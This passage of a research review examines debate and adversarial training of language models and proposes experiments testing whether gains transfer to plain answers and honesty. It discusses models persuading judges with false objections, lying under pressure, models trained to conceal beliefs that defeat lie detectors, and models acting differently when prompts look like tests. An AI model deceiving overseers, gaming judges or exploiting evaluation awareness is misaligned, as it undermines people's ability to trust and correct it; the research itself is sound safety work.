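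Samanta and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation fairly well. With no effective token limit, Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K and the share of its answers that matched its most common answer both rose by about 25 points. But accuracy also rose when the models always chose the most likely next word, and on MATH, the share of problems solved at least once in 20 attempts rose by up to 22 points. Greater consistency alone wouldn't explain either of the last two results, though learning to finish within 256 tokens could partly explain both.

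Debate kept an advantage over plain votes, a comparison that tests the effect of averaging more directly. Some of that advantage could still come from extra samples, because each debate produced six solutions per question and the plain vote used only three. A vote among six independent solutions would be a fairer comparison. Srivastava and colleagues found that debates without training gained little from using more than three copies of the model, which suggests that extra samples soon stop helping, but they did not test this in training.

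The study includes no model trained on plain votes. The closest comparison is between training on every question and training only on questions that led to at least one round of criticism. Accuracy on GSM-Plus rose by 4.4 points on average when training also included the questions on which all copies had agreed from the start. Some of this gain probably came from having more data, but the copies did not argue over the added questions, so a plain vote would have given the same labels.

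Distillation, in which one model learns to copy another's outputs, is a third possible explanation. It is hard to exclude in Lang and colleagues' study, where the strong model's knowledge passes through the transcripts to the weak models and then, as labels, back to a copy of the strong model. In Samanta and colleagues' study, all the debaters were copies of the model in training, so there was no stronger teacher. Copying the majority's solutions also lowered the larger Llama's accuracy on GSM8K in that study, from 57.9% to 42.1%. Srivastava and colleagues found that imitation made two of three Qwen models slightly less accurate on GSM-Plus.

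Reading other copies' arguments during training didn't make a model's own answers more accurate either. When Samanta and colleagues removed those arguments from the training prompts, models answering alone were 0.4 points more accurate on average, although they usually did worse in later debates. So the advantage over plain votes probably exists because the second round produces better solutions and more accurate majorities.

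Yet the accuracy of the majority can't explain all of the gain. With DPO, training on majority votes produced a more accurate model than training on correct answers in six of eight comparisons. Majority votes are less accurate than an answer key, so some of the gain must have come from other changes, such as more consistent or more concise solutions.

Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that their method may amplify the model's existing biases. If most copies of the model answer that 39 is prime, a model rewarded for agreement learns to repeat the mistake, even if one copy correctly factored it as 3 × 13. In adversarial debate, a critic would be rewarded for pointing out the error.

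## Debate and adversarial training rewarded by checked answers

When copies of a model vote on an answer, those that share a mistake can outvote the one that is right. Checking answers against a key avoids this problem. Several groups have trained models among other agents with rewards based on correct answers, an outside checker or the rules of a game, and usually then tested the model alone. Because these experiments have no judge that a model could persuade, they can show only whether skills learned among other agents carry over to a model answering alone. Their results are easy to mistake for evidence about debate training.

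### Learning from conflicting solutions

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, added a second exercise to ordinary RLVR and called the result Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning (SDRL). One training step goes as follows:

1. The model answers each of 256 mathematics problems eight times, with no mention of other agents. The algorithm replaces problems that the model always gets right or always gets wrong.
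2. For 128 of the problems, the algorithm picks two of the eight solutions. One version of the method picks them at random. Another picks a solution with the most common answer and a solution with the second most common.
3. The model then sees one solution as its own earlier answer and the other as another agent's. Its instructions are to find where the two conflict, work out which steps are wrong, and either defend its answer or switch. It responds four or eight times, depending on the model.
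4. Every response from either exercise earns +1 for a right final answer and −1 for a wrong one. The algorithm compares each response with others to the same prompt and updates the model on both exercises together.

A model that abandons a wrong answer gets the same reward as one that defends a right answer, so winning the argument brings no extra reward. The model also spends most of its training answering questions without debate, so it has directly practised what a test without other agents requires.

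The table shows average accuracy on four sets of competition problems, with each model answering alone. The baseline is DAPO, a refined form of RLVR. The last two columns show the accuracy of a majority vote over repeated answers. The SDRL figures in those columns use pairs with the most common answers.

| Model | RLVR | SDRL, random pairs | SDRL, most common answers | RLVR, majority vote | SDRL, majority vote |
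|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 30.8% | 32.0% | 32.3% | 36.2% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 51.1% | 50.6% | 52.4% | 56.2% | 60.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.7% | 54.8% | 56.3% | 58.0% | 65.0% |

Pairing the most common answers raised the accuracy of a single answer by 1.3 to 3.6 points. For the two larger models, the accuracy of the majority vote rose even more. Greater consistency alone would have left majority-vote accuracy roughly unchanged, so it doesn't explain these results well.

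The gains are still small and are reported without error bars. Two of the four problem sets are AIME exams with only 30 problems each, and random pairing slightly lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy. The evidence for transfer beyond mathematics is weaker. Across four other sets of questions, the majority vote's accuracy rose by 1.7 points on average. Most of that rise came from a set of human preferences between chatbot replies, where accuracy went from 43.7% to 49.5%, about the same as guessing between two replies.

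SDRL also had more training than the baseline. The published batch sizes imply that ordinary RLVR made 16 updates per step, and that the second exercise could add up to eight more for the Qwen3 models. To check whether this mattered, Liu, Chen and colleagues stopped an SDRL run of the 4-billion-parameter model after 125 steps, so that it had at most 3,000 updates, compared with 3,200 for RLVR over 200 steps. When five copies then debated, SDRL was clearly more accurate than RLVR (55.8% against 52.9%). But a majority vote of the five answers given before the debate was right 51.8% of the time for SDRL and 52.8% for RLVR.

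Liu, Chen and colleagues conclude that the gains come from the debate data, not from extra computation. This seems right for accuracy in debates, but their shorter run doesn't support it for answers the model gives alone. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SDRL because the shorter run also saw fewer problems. They didn't repeat the comparison with the 8-billion-parameter model, which had improved most.

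Their theory doesn't settle the question either. They model each agent as holding a degree of belief in the right answer. On average, counting other agents' answers doesn't change this belief. The belief rises only if the agent's own critique favours the right answer more strongly than its current belief does. This explains how training on critiques could improve revisions, but it doesn't cover the answer an agent gives before reading anyone else's.

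### Critics that start from other models' answers

In *MADA-RL*, Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained three proposers, which they call generators, and three critics from the same 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. Each agent trained on its own set of 7,500 mathematics problems and updated only a small set of added weights. The proposers trained alone, with a reward for right answers and a smaller one for brevity. Each critic then read a problem with all three proposers' answers and wrote its own answer. The critic's reward also depended on the accuracy and length of its own answer, so it didn't have to criticize the proposers' answers.

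The paper's main idea is a "counterfactual advantage", which compares a critic with the proposers:

advantage = 2 × (c − g) + l

Here c is 1 if the critic's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, g is the share of proposers that were right, and l is the length reward, between −0.5 and 0.5. Without the length reward, a right answer scores +2 if every proposer was wrong and 0 if every proposer was right. A wrong answer scores 0 if every proposer was wrong and −2 if every proposer was right.

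Pulici and colleagues argue that this teaches critics to correct the proposers instead of repeating them. But on any one problem, the reward for a right answer is always two higher than the reward for a wrong one. Since g doesn't depend on what the critic writes, subtracting it can make learning more or less noisy but doesn't change its average direction. The experiments fit this reading. Critics trained with the standard advantage did 0.8 points worse, which could easily be chance (p = 0.095). The trained critics corrected the proposers on 19.6% of questions, compared with 18.5% for the original model in the same role and 19.3% for another model not trained as a critic.

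The six agents together scored 41.9% on five mathematics tests, compared with 39.9% for six copies of the original model following the same procedure. Pulici and colleagues also tested the trained proposers without the other agents. They scored 36.7% and the original model scored 36.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Even a real difference would be evidence about ordinary RLVR, because the proposers had never trained with other agents. The critics had trained with other agents, but the published test doesn't include critics answering alone.

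The study also doesn't include a matched run without the other agents. The nearest comparison is a retrained version of an existing RLVR method, DeepScaleR, which updated slightly more weights and scored 36.9% alone. The six-agent procedure generates about 34,000 tokens per question, and Pulici and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't compared it with voting using the same number of tokens. MADA-RL is therefore a way to build a better group of models, and so far we can learn almost nothing from it about standalone accuracy.

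### A checker for the critic's objections

The critic has a more adversarial role in *RLAC*, the 2025 study by Wu, Zhang and colleagues. They wanted to train models on tasks where an output can fail in too many ways to check them all. A biography is accurate only if every fact in it is right, and a program works only if it handles every possible input. An output that fails its hardest check therefore fails as a whole, so the critic's job is to find that check. In symbols, training aims for

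max over proposers, min over critics, of the average of R(output, check)

where R is 1 if the output passes the check that the critic chose and 0 if it fails.

For biographies, the critic picks a sentence and states, in at most eight words, the claim it thinks is false. A validator checks whether the sentence makes this claim and, if so, looks the claim up in Wikipedia. The critic wins if the claim is false. The proposer wins if the claim is true or the sentence doesn't make it. For programs, the critic writes a test input, and the validator runs both the proposer's program and a reference solution on it. The critic wins if their outputs differ. The algorithm updates both models with DPO, favouring biographies or programs that passed over those that failed, and objections that exposed an error over those that didn't.

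The critic is not used after training. In both training and testing, the proposer is told only to write a biography or a program, so the results measure how accurate it is on its own. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that wrote eight-sentence biographies of 50 people who were not in the training set.

| Training | Share of facts correct | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts per biography | Checks used in training |
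|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3% | 22.5 | 12.0 | – |
| Learned reward model | 72.3% | 23.3 | 8.9 | – |
| Checking every fact | 86.7% | 25.1 | 3.8 | 439,000 |
| Trained critic | 88.9% | 24.3 | 3.0 | 77,000 |

Training with a critic did slightly better than checking every fact, with less than a fifth of the checks. The gains on code were smaller. Training with a critic raised a 7-billion-parameter base model's average score on several programming benchmarks from 50.8% to 53.2%, compared with 52.3% for an existing method that runs a fixed set of tests. The instruction-tuned version of the model went from 55.1% to 56.6% with a critic and to 55.9% with fixed tests. The critic's advantage was again mostly efficiency, as it needed 192,000 test runs instead of about 7.9 million and used 2,000 problems instead of 22,000.

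The runs without a critic are good baselines, but they don't use the same number of checks or the same total computation as the runs with one. Writing objections and training a second model also take computation, and Wu, Zhang and colleagues count only the checks. Counting checks is right when each one is expensive, as with a laboratory test or an expert's time. When checks are cheap, a developer might do as well by running more of them instead of adding a critic.

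The study also compares trained critics with static ones. In biographies written by a 4-billion-parameter model, 82.5% of the facts were correct after training with a static critic and 81.7% after training with a trained one. The higher percentage is misleading because the proposer trained with a static critic had learned to say less. Its biographies averaged 17.8 correct facts, down from 19.6 before any training, while the proposer with a trained critic averaged 21.6.

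On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the score was 93.3% with the trained critic and 92.1% with the static one, a difference of two problems. On the disputed question of whether static critics are good enough, this comparison favours training the critic, mainly because of the biography results.

In another run, Wu, Zhang and colleagues replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones. The share of correct facts ended at 60.7%, slightly below the untrained model's 61.9%, so having a critic did not by itself make the proposer more accurate.

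### Games with an opponent, tests without one

SDRL and RLAC both include practice on plain prompts, so neither shows how a model performs alone after training only against an opponent. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing this in *SPIRAL*, where they trained models only on two-player games and then tested them on mathematics and science questions.

The games were tic-tac-toe, a poker game with very few cards, and a negotiation over resources. One model played both sides. It reasoned in writing before each move and received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Some roles make winning easier, such as moving first in tic-tac-toe, so the algorithm subtracted from each reward the running average for that role in that game. Without this adjustment, the model stopped writing out its reasoning, and its accuracy in mathematics fell from 35% to 12%.

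The table shows average accuracy on eight sets of reasoning questions. As a control, Liu, Yu and colleagues trained models to imitate 25,000 winning games played by a larger Qwen model.

| Model | Before | Imitating games | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3 8B, base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker 8B, base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
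| DeepSeek-Distill 7B, trained to reason | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

They also varied the opponent. Training against random moves collapsed, and training against a fixed Gemini model helped less than self-play, although the trained model went from winning no games against Gemini to winning 62.5%. As further evidence of transfer, they had GPT-4.1 classify the reasoning in games and in mathematics solutions. Late in training, the model worked through separate cases in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. Expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions.

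The large gains all came from base models, which have had no training in answering questions. The models that already had such training gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. The base models may have learned from the games mainly to write out their reasoning and finish with a clear answer, which they could learn from almost any reinforcement learning. A run that used the same amount of computation for RLVR on mathematics problems would show how much the games contributed, but Liu, Yu and colleagues didn't include one.

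A later study, *STRATAGEM* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026), reran SPIRAL's official code on the smaller Qwen model. On the 40 AMC 2023 contest problems, the trained model scored 45% and the untrained one 50%, a difference of two problems. The original paper reports a rise from 42.4% to 61.6%. On university-level science problems, the rerun found a large gain, from 24.3% to 42.3%. The effect seems to be real in some cases, but its size varies a lot between setups.

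Feng and colleagues argue that game results don't show whether a model used reasoning that applies elsewhere or tricks that work only in one game. They therefore have GPT-4 score how abstract the model's reasoning is, and they give more weight to games where the reasoning scores high. This improved on SPIRAL in most of their tests, but it makes the reward depend partly on a model's judgment again.

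*GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the more informative comparison. It trained smaller models to imitate a 32-billion-parameter model playing SPIRAL's three games. On 13 sets of reasoning questions, this raised the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 45.5% to 60.6%. Training on the same number of tokens from the larger model's solutions to ordinary reasoning problems raised it to 60.8%. Imitating only the moves, without the reasoning, lowered it to 28.8%. Most of the benefit in this experiment therefore came from the larger model's written reasoning, and it hardly mattered whether that reasoning was about a game.

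Li and colleagues then added self-play on SPIRAL's games, which raised accuracy by a further 1.9 points for this model and by 0.2 to 1.1 points for three others. Even with many more games and a new training algorithm, self-play added only 0.3 to 2.8 points. These gains are probably a better estimate of how much playing against an opponent helps a model that can already write out its reasoning. They are also close to the two-point gain from debate in the Gemini study, but the tests and rewards differ too much for the similarity to mean much.

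### Checkers that don't listen to arguments

These experiments make it plausible that a model can learn something from training with other agents and use it when answering alone. RLAC provides the strongest evidence, and the 8-billion-parameter SDRL run adds some support. Neither supports the same conclusion about a model that learns from a judge's approval, because both base their rewards on checked answers and so leave out the judge, the part of debate that has caused the most trouble.

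In RLAC, a critic that objects to a true statement loses, however forcefully it argues, whereas critics in the Gemini and Qwen studies often won with such objections. RLAC's validators can still make mistakes, because Wikipedia has gaps and a language model wrote the reference programs. A critic could therefore learn to choose checks that the validator gets wrong. But arguing well doesn't make those mistakes more likely, and the proposer can't get a program that crashes accepted by defending it.

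RLAC compares two existing methods for training the same 7-billion-parameter base model on the same 22,000 coding problems. The method that based rewards on running tests raised the model's average score from 50.8% to 52.3%, while the one that used a reward model's scores lowered it to 49.1%. Neither method included an opponent, and nobody has yet tested on these problems whether adding a critic would make the reward model's scores safe to train on.

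## Experiments that could isolate the effect on unchallenged answers

No study has yet trained a model to persuade a judge and then reported how well it answers plain questions. Existing methods are enough to test this, given a second set of instructions at test time, a fair comparison model, and enough questions and training runs to detect an effect of a point or two.

### Two ways of training and two ways of asking

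Researchers would start from one model and train two versions of it on the same problems with the same judge. One version would face an opponent during training, and the other would face only the judge. They would then test both versions on new questions, once with a plain request for the answer and once with the training instructions, which announce an opponent. Nobody has to write a critique during the test, since only the opening answer counts. The results might look like this (all the numbers are invented):

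| Training | Plain question | Opponent announced |
|---|---|---|
| Judge only | 72.0% | 72.5% |
| Judge and opponent | 73.2% | 75.0% |
| Gain from the opponent | 1.2 points | 2.5 points |

Transfer is the share of the gain that remains when nobody mentions a debate:

transfer = plain-prompt gain / gain under debate instructions = 1.2 / 2.5 = 0.48

In this example, a user who just asks a question would get about half of the benefit. A transfer of 1 would mean that the warning doesn't affect the gain, and a transfer of 0 would mean that the model does better only when it expects a critic. Transfer would be negative if training with an opponent made plain answers worse, and above 1 if the warning reduced the gain, for example by making the model write defensively.

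Both gains are the debate-trained model's improvement over the judge-trained one. If the original model scored 66% under either prompt, the debate-trained model would have gained 7.2 points over it on plain questions and 9.0 points when the prompt announced an opponent, a ratio of 0.80. That ratio would mostly reflect what both models learned from the judge, so it would overstate how well the opponent's contribution transfers to plain questions.

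The ratio is also unstable when the gains are small. If each gain in the example had a margin of error of two points, the gain under debate instructions could be as low as 0.5 points, and the ratio could have almost any value. The plain-prompt gain should therefore be the main result, with the ratio as a supplement.

The prompt that Kenton and colleagues used warns the model about an opponent, describes a weaker judge, and demands legible reasoning. Comparing it with a prompt that omits all of this would not show which part mattered. A third prompt could ask for careful, legible work without mentioning a judge or an opponent. All three prompts should keep the same answer format and length limit, because models in several earlier experiments improved partly by learning to finish within the limit.

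Both versions should also get the same instructions in training. Another pair of runs could use plain instructions throughout, so that the proposer faces a critic but is never warned about it. RLAC did this with an external checker. If plain training instructions produced the same gain with a persuadable judge, developers could avoid the transfer problem.

### Controls

The comparison is fair only if the opponent is the main difference between the two training runs. Each of these controls removes a different rival explanation:

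- Use the same learning rate and the same number of updates on solutions. Otherwise the debate-trained model may stay accurate for longer only because it learns more slowly, which is possible in the Gemini study. Researchers could also plot accuracy against the KL divergence from the original model, to compare the two versions after they have changed by similar amounts.
- Give the judge the same amount of computation in both runs. A judge that reads a critique spends more tokens on each solution, and it might do as well by thinking for longer or voting more often. The critic's own computation could also pay for extra votes in the judge-only run.
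- Train one proposer against a static critic. If its answers improve as much, the benefit comes from having criticism and not from an opponent that adapts.
- Replace the critique with irrelevant text of equal length, such as a critique of a solution to another problem. This tests whether a longer transcript or a hostile tone simply makes the judge stricter. A stricter judge might be harder to hack even if it learned nothing from the critique.
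- Give the proposer and the critic separate weights. When they share weights, practice at finding errors might improve the model's solutions directly, even if the critiques never helped the judge. Practice at bluffing might also make them worse.
- Train one model with RLVR, using the same prompts and number of updates. This gives an estimate of the ceiling, and it shows how much of the gain any accurate reward would produce.

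The static-critic run needs the same number of solution updates as the others, or the difference in learning speed will return.

The run with separate weights tests how debate training improves accuracy more than whether it is useful. If the gain disappeared with separate weights, debate training with shared weights would still have made the model more accurate, but the improvement would have come from practising criticism. A developer might be able to train criticism without a debate, using less compute.

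### Checkpoints fixed in advance

Researchers should decide before training which checkpoints they will test, because choosing the best one afterwards favours a method that stays near its peak for longer, as debate did in the Gemini study. Suppose two methods both peak at a true accuracy of 74%, and each measurement has a standard error of one point. One method stays at 74% for ten checkpoints, and the other for two before declining. The best of ten measurements will average about 75.5% and the best of two about 74.6%, so the first method's peak will appear almost a point higher.

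Choosing a checkpoint on one set of questions and reporting its accuracy on another removes this bias, but a developer without an answer key couldn't choose that way. It would be better to choose the checkpoints in advance, for example those at a quarter, half and the end of a fixed training budget. Reporting all three would also show whether a method peaks early and declines.

Averaging over neighbouring checkpoints makes the measurement more precise. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Sida Wang (2025) used 500 software-repair tasks to compare two training runs that began from the same checkpoint. With one answer per task, the difference between the runs was 1.7 standard errors, below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors.

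### The number of questions

The Gemini study found a difference of about two points at an accuracy near 75%. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, with a 5% risk of a false positive. If each model answers its own set of independent questions once, the number of questions per model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 / 0.02² ≈ 7,350

or about 7,500 with a small margin for unusable answers. Here 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard normal values for the chosen false-positive rate and power, and 0.75 × 0.25 is the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer.

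Giving both models the same questions reduces this number, because some questions are hard for both and no longer add noise to the difference. Sampling several answers to each question reduces it further. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, combines the two in one formula:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

δ is the difference to be detected. K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers sampled from each model per question. σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much a model's score varies between attempts at the same question. ω² measures how much the true difference between the models varies from question to question, and more sampling can't reduce it.

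Sida Wang's results suggest realistic values for σ² and ω². In many benchmarks, the chance of solving a question varies across questions so that σ² is about half of the single-answer variance, or 0.094 at 75% accuracy. For different finished models on one mathematics benchmark, the standard error from the choice of questions was usually less than half of the standard error from sampling answers. For the two related training runs, it was about a sixth. An intermediate ratio of about a third gives an ω² of 0.019.

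| Test | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| Different questions for each model, one answer each | 7,350 per model |
| Same questions, one answer each | 4,040 |
| Same questions, four answers each | 1,290 |
| Same questions, eight answers each | 830 |
| Same questions, 32 answers each | 480 |

Sampling eight answers to each of 830 questions generates more text than sampling one answer to each of 4,040, but it needs fewer questions, and good unpublished problems are usually scarcer than computation. The two AIME exams from a single year are far too small a test because they have only 30 problems in total. With eight answers to each problem, the same formula gives a smallest reliably detectable difference of about 10 points, and unlimited sampling would lower it only to about seven.

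Miller warns against reducing noise by making a model's word choices less random, because this changes the behaviour being studied. This matters especially here because debate training may itself make answers more consistent. To check for this, researchers should report average accuracy at the level of randomness users would encounter and, separately, the accuracy of the model's most likely answer.

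These numbers also hold only if the questions are independent. When several questions concern one passage, as in QuALITY, the answers tend to be right or wrong together. On one reading-comprehension benchmark, Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error, so the same precision would require nine times as many questions. Rephrasing old questions doesn't produce independent ones, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) treats all the paraphrases of a question as one unit.

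Measuring transfer precisely takes much more data. Suppose the gain is two points with the warning and one point without it. Under similar assumptions, detecting that one-point difference between the gains takes about 5,100 questions, with eight answers to each question under each prompt.

Showing that debate training has no important effect on plain answers also takes a lot of data, because failing to find a difference isn't evidence that there is none. *A Calibrated Instrument* uses equivalence tests, in which researchers decide in advance how small an effect must be to count as negligible. With a threshold of one point in either direction, they would need about 3,600 questions with eight answers each. The paper also runs its analysis on two samples from a single model, where any difference must be an error. A debate experiment could include the same check with little extra work.

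With six training conditions and several checkpoints, some comparisons will look significant by chance. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing models, reanalysed a public leaderboard and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Naming one main comparison in advance avoids most of this problem.

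### The number of training runs

Testing on more questions can't compensate for too few training runs. The calculations above show whether two particular models differ, but a second run of the same method might produce a noticeably different model. Sida Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed. Significant differences appeared more often than chance would predict on one benchmark and less often on another, so researchers can't assume this variation will be a particular size.

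If repeated runs differ with a standard deviation of one point, detecting a two-point effect takes five or six runs of each method, no matter how many questions are used. The Gemini study's three baseline runs and four debate runs were somewhat too few by this standard.

Five runs each of judge-only training, debate and the four additional training conditions in the list of controls would make 30 runs. The 2026 debate experiment on Qwen cost $250 per run, so at that rate the total would be about $7,500. Harder problems and longer reasoning could easily raise the cost tenfold, and further conditions would add to it, but an academic group could still afford the experiment. Researchers who have kept their checkpoints could start at almost no cost by testing them with a plain prompt.

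### Separating honesty from ability

A wrong answer on a mathematics test may be a mistake or a lie. To tell them apart, researchers need questions that the model can demonstrably answer and some pressure to answer otherwise. The MASK benchmark of Ren and colleagues has 1,500 such cases. Each concerns a proposition with a missing value, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, and the test has four steps:

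1. The model answers a pressure prompt, which people have written to give it a reason to state something false.
2. It answers a neutral question about the same proposition three times. For yes-or-no propositions, it also answers two related questions.
3. A second language model converts each reply into a value for the proposition, or records that the reply gave none.
4. A program compares the values. If the neutral answers are inconsistent, the model has no belief to contradict. If they are consistent and the answer under pressure differs, the program counts a lie.

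*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six forms of pressure, including asking the model to stand by an earlier falsehood, invent statistics or continue a misleading draft. In one form, the prompt supplies the true facts and encourages the model to hide them. This form is especially useful for comparing two models because both have the same facts to work from.

Ren and colleagues labelled 150 cases by hand, and their automated results agreed with these labels 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, after it had answered and the pressure had been removed. Its replies matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases. These figures support using the test to find large differences, but an effect of two or three points could easily come from labelling errors.

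The main MASK score could mislead someone studying debate training in two ways. The score is the share of cases without a lie, so a model that learned to evade every awkward question would score perfectly. A model can also lie more often because it has consistent beliefs in more cases. Suppose a model has a consistent belief in 70% of cases before training and 85% after it, and lies in 40% of those cases both times. Its lie rate rises from 28% to 34%, although it is no more likely to lie when it has a belief. Researchers should therefore report evasions separately and compare the two models only on questions where both have the same belief.

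*Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) used a similar comparison to test whether a training method had reduced lying. It left out questions on which the model showed no belief and took the majority of three replies to each prompt. It then compared the trained and original models on the same items with McNemar's test, which depends only on the items where the two differ. One of the trained models had a low lie rate because it often failed to answer the question. In 32% of cases under pressure, it never finished its reasoning, and about 10% of its replies answered a question it had made up. An honesty test should therefore also check that the model still gives sensible answers.

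For debate training, the most relevant pressure is an evaluator who favours a wrong answer. Researchers could ask each model a set of mathematics questions ten times and keep the questions that both models answer correctly at least nine times. A model with a 60% chance of solving a question would pass this filter only about 5% of the time, while one with a 95% chance would pass about 91% of the time. The researchers would then ask the remaining questions again, adding to the prompt that a reviewer will reward agreement with a particular wrong answer. The prompt should give the model an incentive but no new evidence, because a model that changes its mind on new evidence isn't lying.

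The models need to answer the same questions again without pressure, since some questions will have passed the filter by luck. Suppose both models are right 96% of the time on this retest, but under pressure the judge-trained model falls to 81% and the debate-trained model to 88%. Debate training would then have roughly halved the effect of the pressure, from 15 points to eight. A difference in ability would not explain this, because both models did equally well without pressure.

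### Newer honesty tests and their limits

The MASK scores published in 2025 no longer describe current models well. *Lies We Can See* (2026) ran the public part of the benchmark on 12 newer models and found that GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini were highly honest by MASK's measure. Both still did about as well as the average model at playing an impostor in a game of deception. Lying in a game isn't necessarily dishonest, but the result suggests that a good MASK score is a poor guide to whether a model can deceive when its role calls for it. If newer models already lie rarely on MASK, the benchmark will have little room to show an improvement from debate training.

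In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) built a more recent set of questions called Varied Deception. They began with trivia questions, removed those with wrong or ambiguous answers, and kept only those the model under test answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They paired each question with one instruction that encouraged honesty and one that encouraged lying, drawn from 64 of each kind. Half of the lying instructions also told the model to keep up the lie if challenged.

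A debate experiment needs this filter for what a model knows. But Cooney and colleagues designed the set to test lie detectors, and some of its prompts order the model to lie. A model that lies when ordered to may be obedient but otherwise honest, so researchers studying debate training would do better to keep the filter and replace those orders with incentives to lie.

Cooney and colleagues' results on lie detectors give another reason for caution. Three detectors that used a model's internal activations or word probabilities had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 on models instructed to lie. On 13 models that had learned to conceal something through training, the medians were only 0.50 to 0.65, where 0.50 is chance. A detector that read the models' private reasoning reached 0.82, partly because the team had chosen models that stated their hidden beliefs there. Any dishonesty caused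 by debate training would also come from training, so researchers can't yet rely on these detectors to find it.

Training can also change what a model believes. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of models trained to deceive, and found little evidence that most of them still believed the truth they were supposedly hiding. A debate-trained model that defends a wrong answer might also have come to believe it. Researchers should therefore test the model's beliefs again after training, using neutral questions in several contexts.

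### Tasks without an answer key

These experiments all require known correct answers. On a task where nobody knows the right answer, such as judging a research plan, the simplest approach is to have a stronger model score the answers. This model should come from a different family and take no part in training, so that the proposer can't have learned its weaknesses. It should see only the opening answers, in random order, without labels showing which model wrote them.

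Researchers first need to measure this judge's errors on similar tasks with known answers. If it accepts a share t of right answers and a share f of wrong ones, they can estimate the true share of right answers:

share right = (acceptance rate − f) / (t − f)

Suppose that t is 90% and f is 20%. If the judge accepts 66.2% of a model's answers, about 66% of them are right.

The correction fails if one model's wrong answers are more convincing than the other's. Suppose a second model is also right 66% of the time, but the judge accepts 30% of its wrong answers. The judge will accept 69.6% of its answers, and the formula with f = 20% will put its accuracy at 71%. The second model will seem five points more accurate when it is only more persuasive. Since training a model to please a judge may well make its wrong answers more convincing, researchers have to measure f separately for each trained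 model. They also need experts to check a sample of answers from the actual task, because the judge's error rates may differ from those on the practice tasks.

Forecasting questions offer another way around the problem. Nobody knows the answers during training, so the judge can't rely on an answer key, but researchers can score the answers once the events have been settled. Even a good forecaster is often wrong about a single event, though, so detecting a small improvement could take even more questions than in mathematics.

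### Tests that look like tests

A model may behave differently when a prompt looks like part of an evaluation. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) asked several Google models whether they would expect to see certain system prompts in real use. All except Gemma rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When asked who probably wrote the MASK prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher or a machine learning engineer.

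One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini responded with a story scene that described the agent's posture and expression. Under MASK, the agent's false assurance would count as a lie, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to deceive anyone. Comparing two models on the same prompts reduces this problem, since both may treat the prompts as fiction. The problem could remain if practice at playing a debater makes a model quicker to take on other roles, as it might.

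Recognising a test could distort accuracy results too. A contest problem looks like a test even when nobody mentions a critic. A model that had learned to be careful whenever a problem looked like a test would do equally well whether or not the prompt mentioned a critic, and researchers would wrongly conclude that the benefit carries over to ordinary use. They could check for this by putting the same problem inside an everyday request. For example, the question about primes between 20 and 40 could come from someone numbering lockers for a puzzle hunt. If the debate-trained model kept its lead on the bare problem but had a smaller one on the everyday version, the lead would depend on recognising a test.

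Researchers could also ask the trained models how plausible each prompt seems, as Smith and colleagues did. They note that the question itself may make a model suspicious, so it belongs in a separate conversation after the main test.

### What the existing studies include

None of the studies that trained a model made the full two-by-two comparison or tested honesty under pressure. Those that reported plain-prompt accuracy did not reward a model for persuading a judge. The first three studies in the table assigned debaters the answers to defend, so they could not measure proposer accuracy.

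| Study | Source of the reward or labels | Plain-prompt accuracy | Closest run without an opponent or debate | Other useful comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* | Judge's scores | No | None | Judge that read no arguments |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Judge's confidence | No | Consultancy with the same training method | A second judge |
| Guan and Hou | Estimator's probabilities | No | None | Three model sizes |
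| Kenton and colleagues | Judge's votes | No | RLAIF at four times the learning rate | RLVR ceiling; static critic, without figures |
| Debate experiment on Qwen and MATH | Judge's verdict | No | Consultancy, one seed | RLVR ceiling, one seed |
| Lang and colleagues | Labels from models that read debates | Yes | Ordinary weak labels | Training on correct labels |
| Samanta and colleagues | Majority after a cooperative debate | Yes | Majority before the debate | Training on correct answers; longer length limit |
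| Srivastava and colleagues | Agreement with the group | Yes | None | Six training configurations |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | Correct answers | Yes | RLVR | Shorter run with a similar number of updates |
| Pulici and colleagues | Correct answers | Proposers only | None with matched training | Critics trained with the standard advantage |
| RLAC | External checker | Yes | Fixed checks; learned reward model | Static critic; random verdicts; separate weights |
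| SPIRAL | Rules of a game | Yes | Imitation of winning games | Fixed and random opponents |
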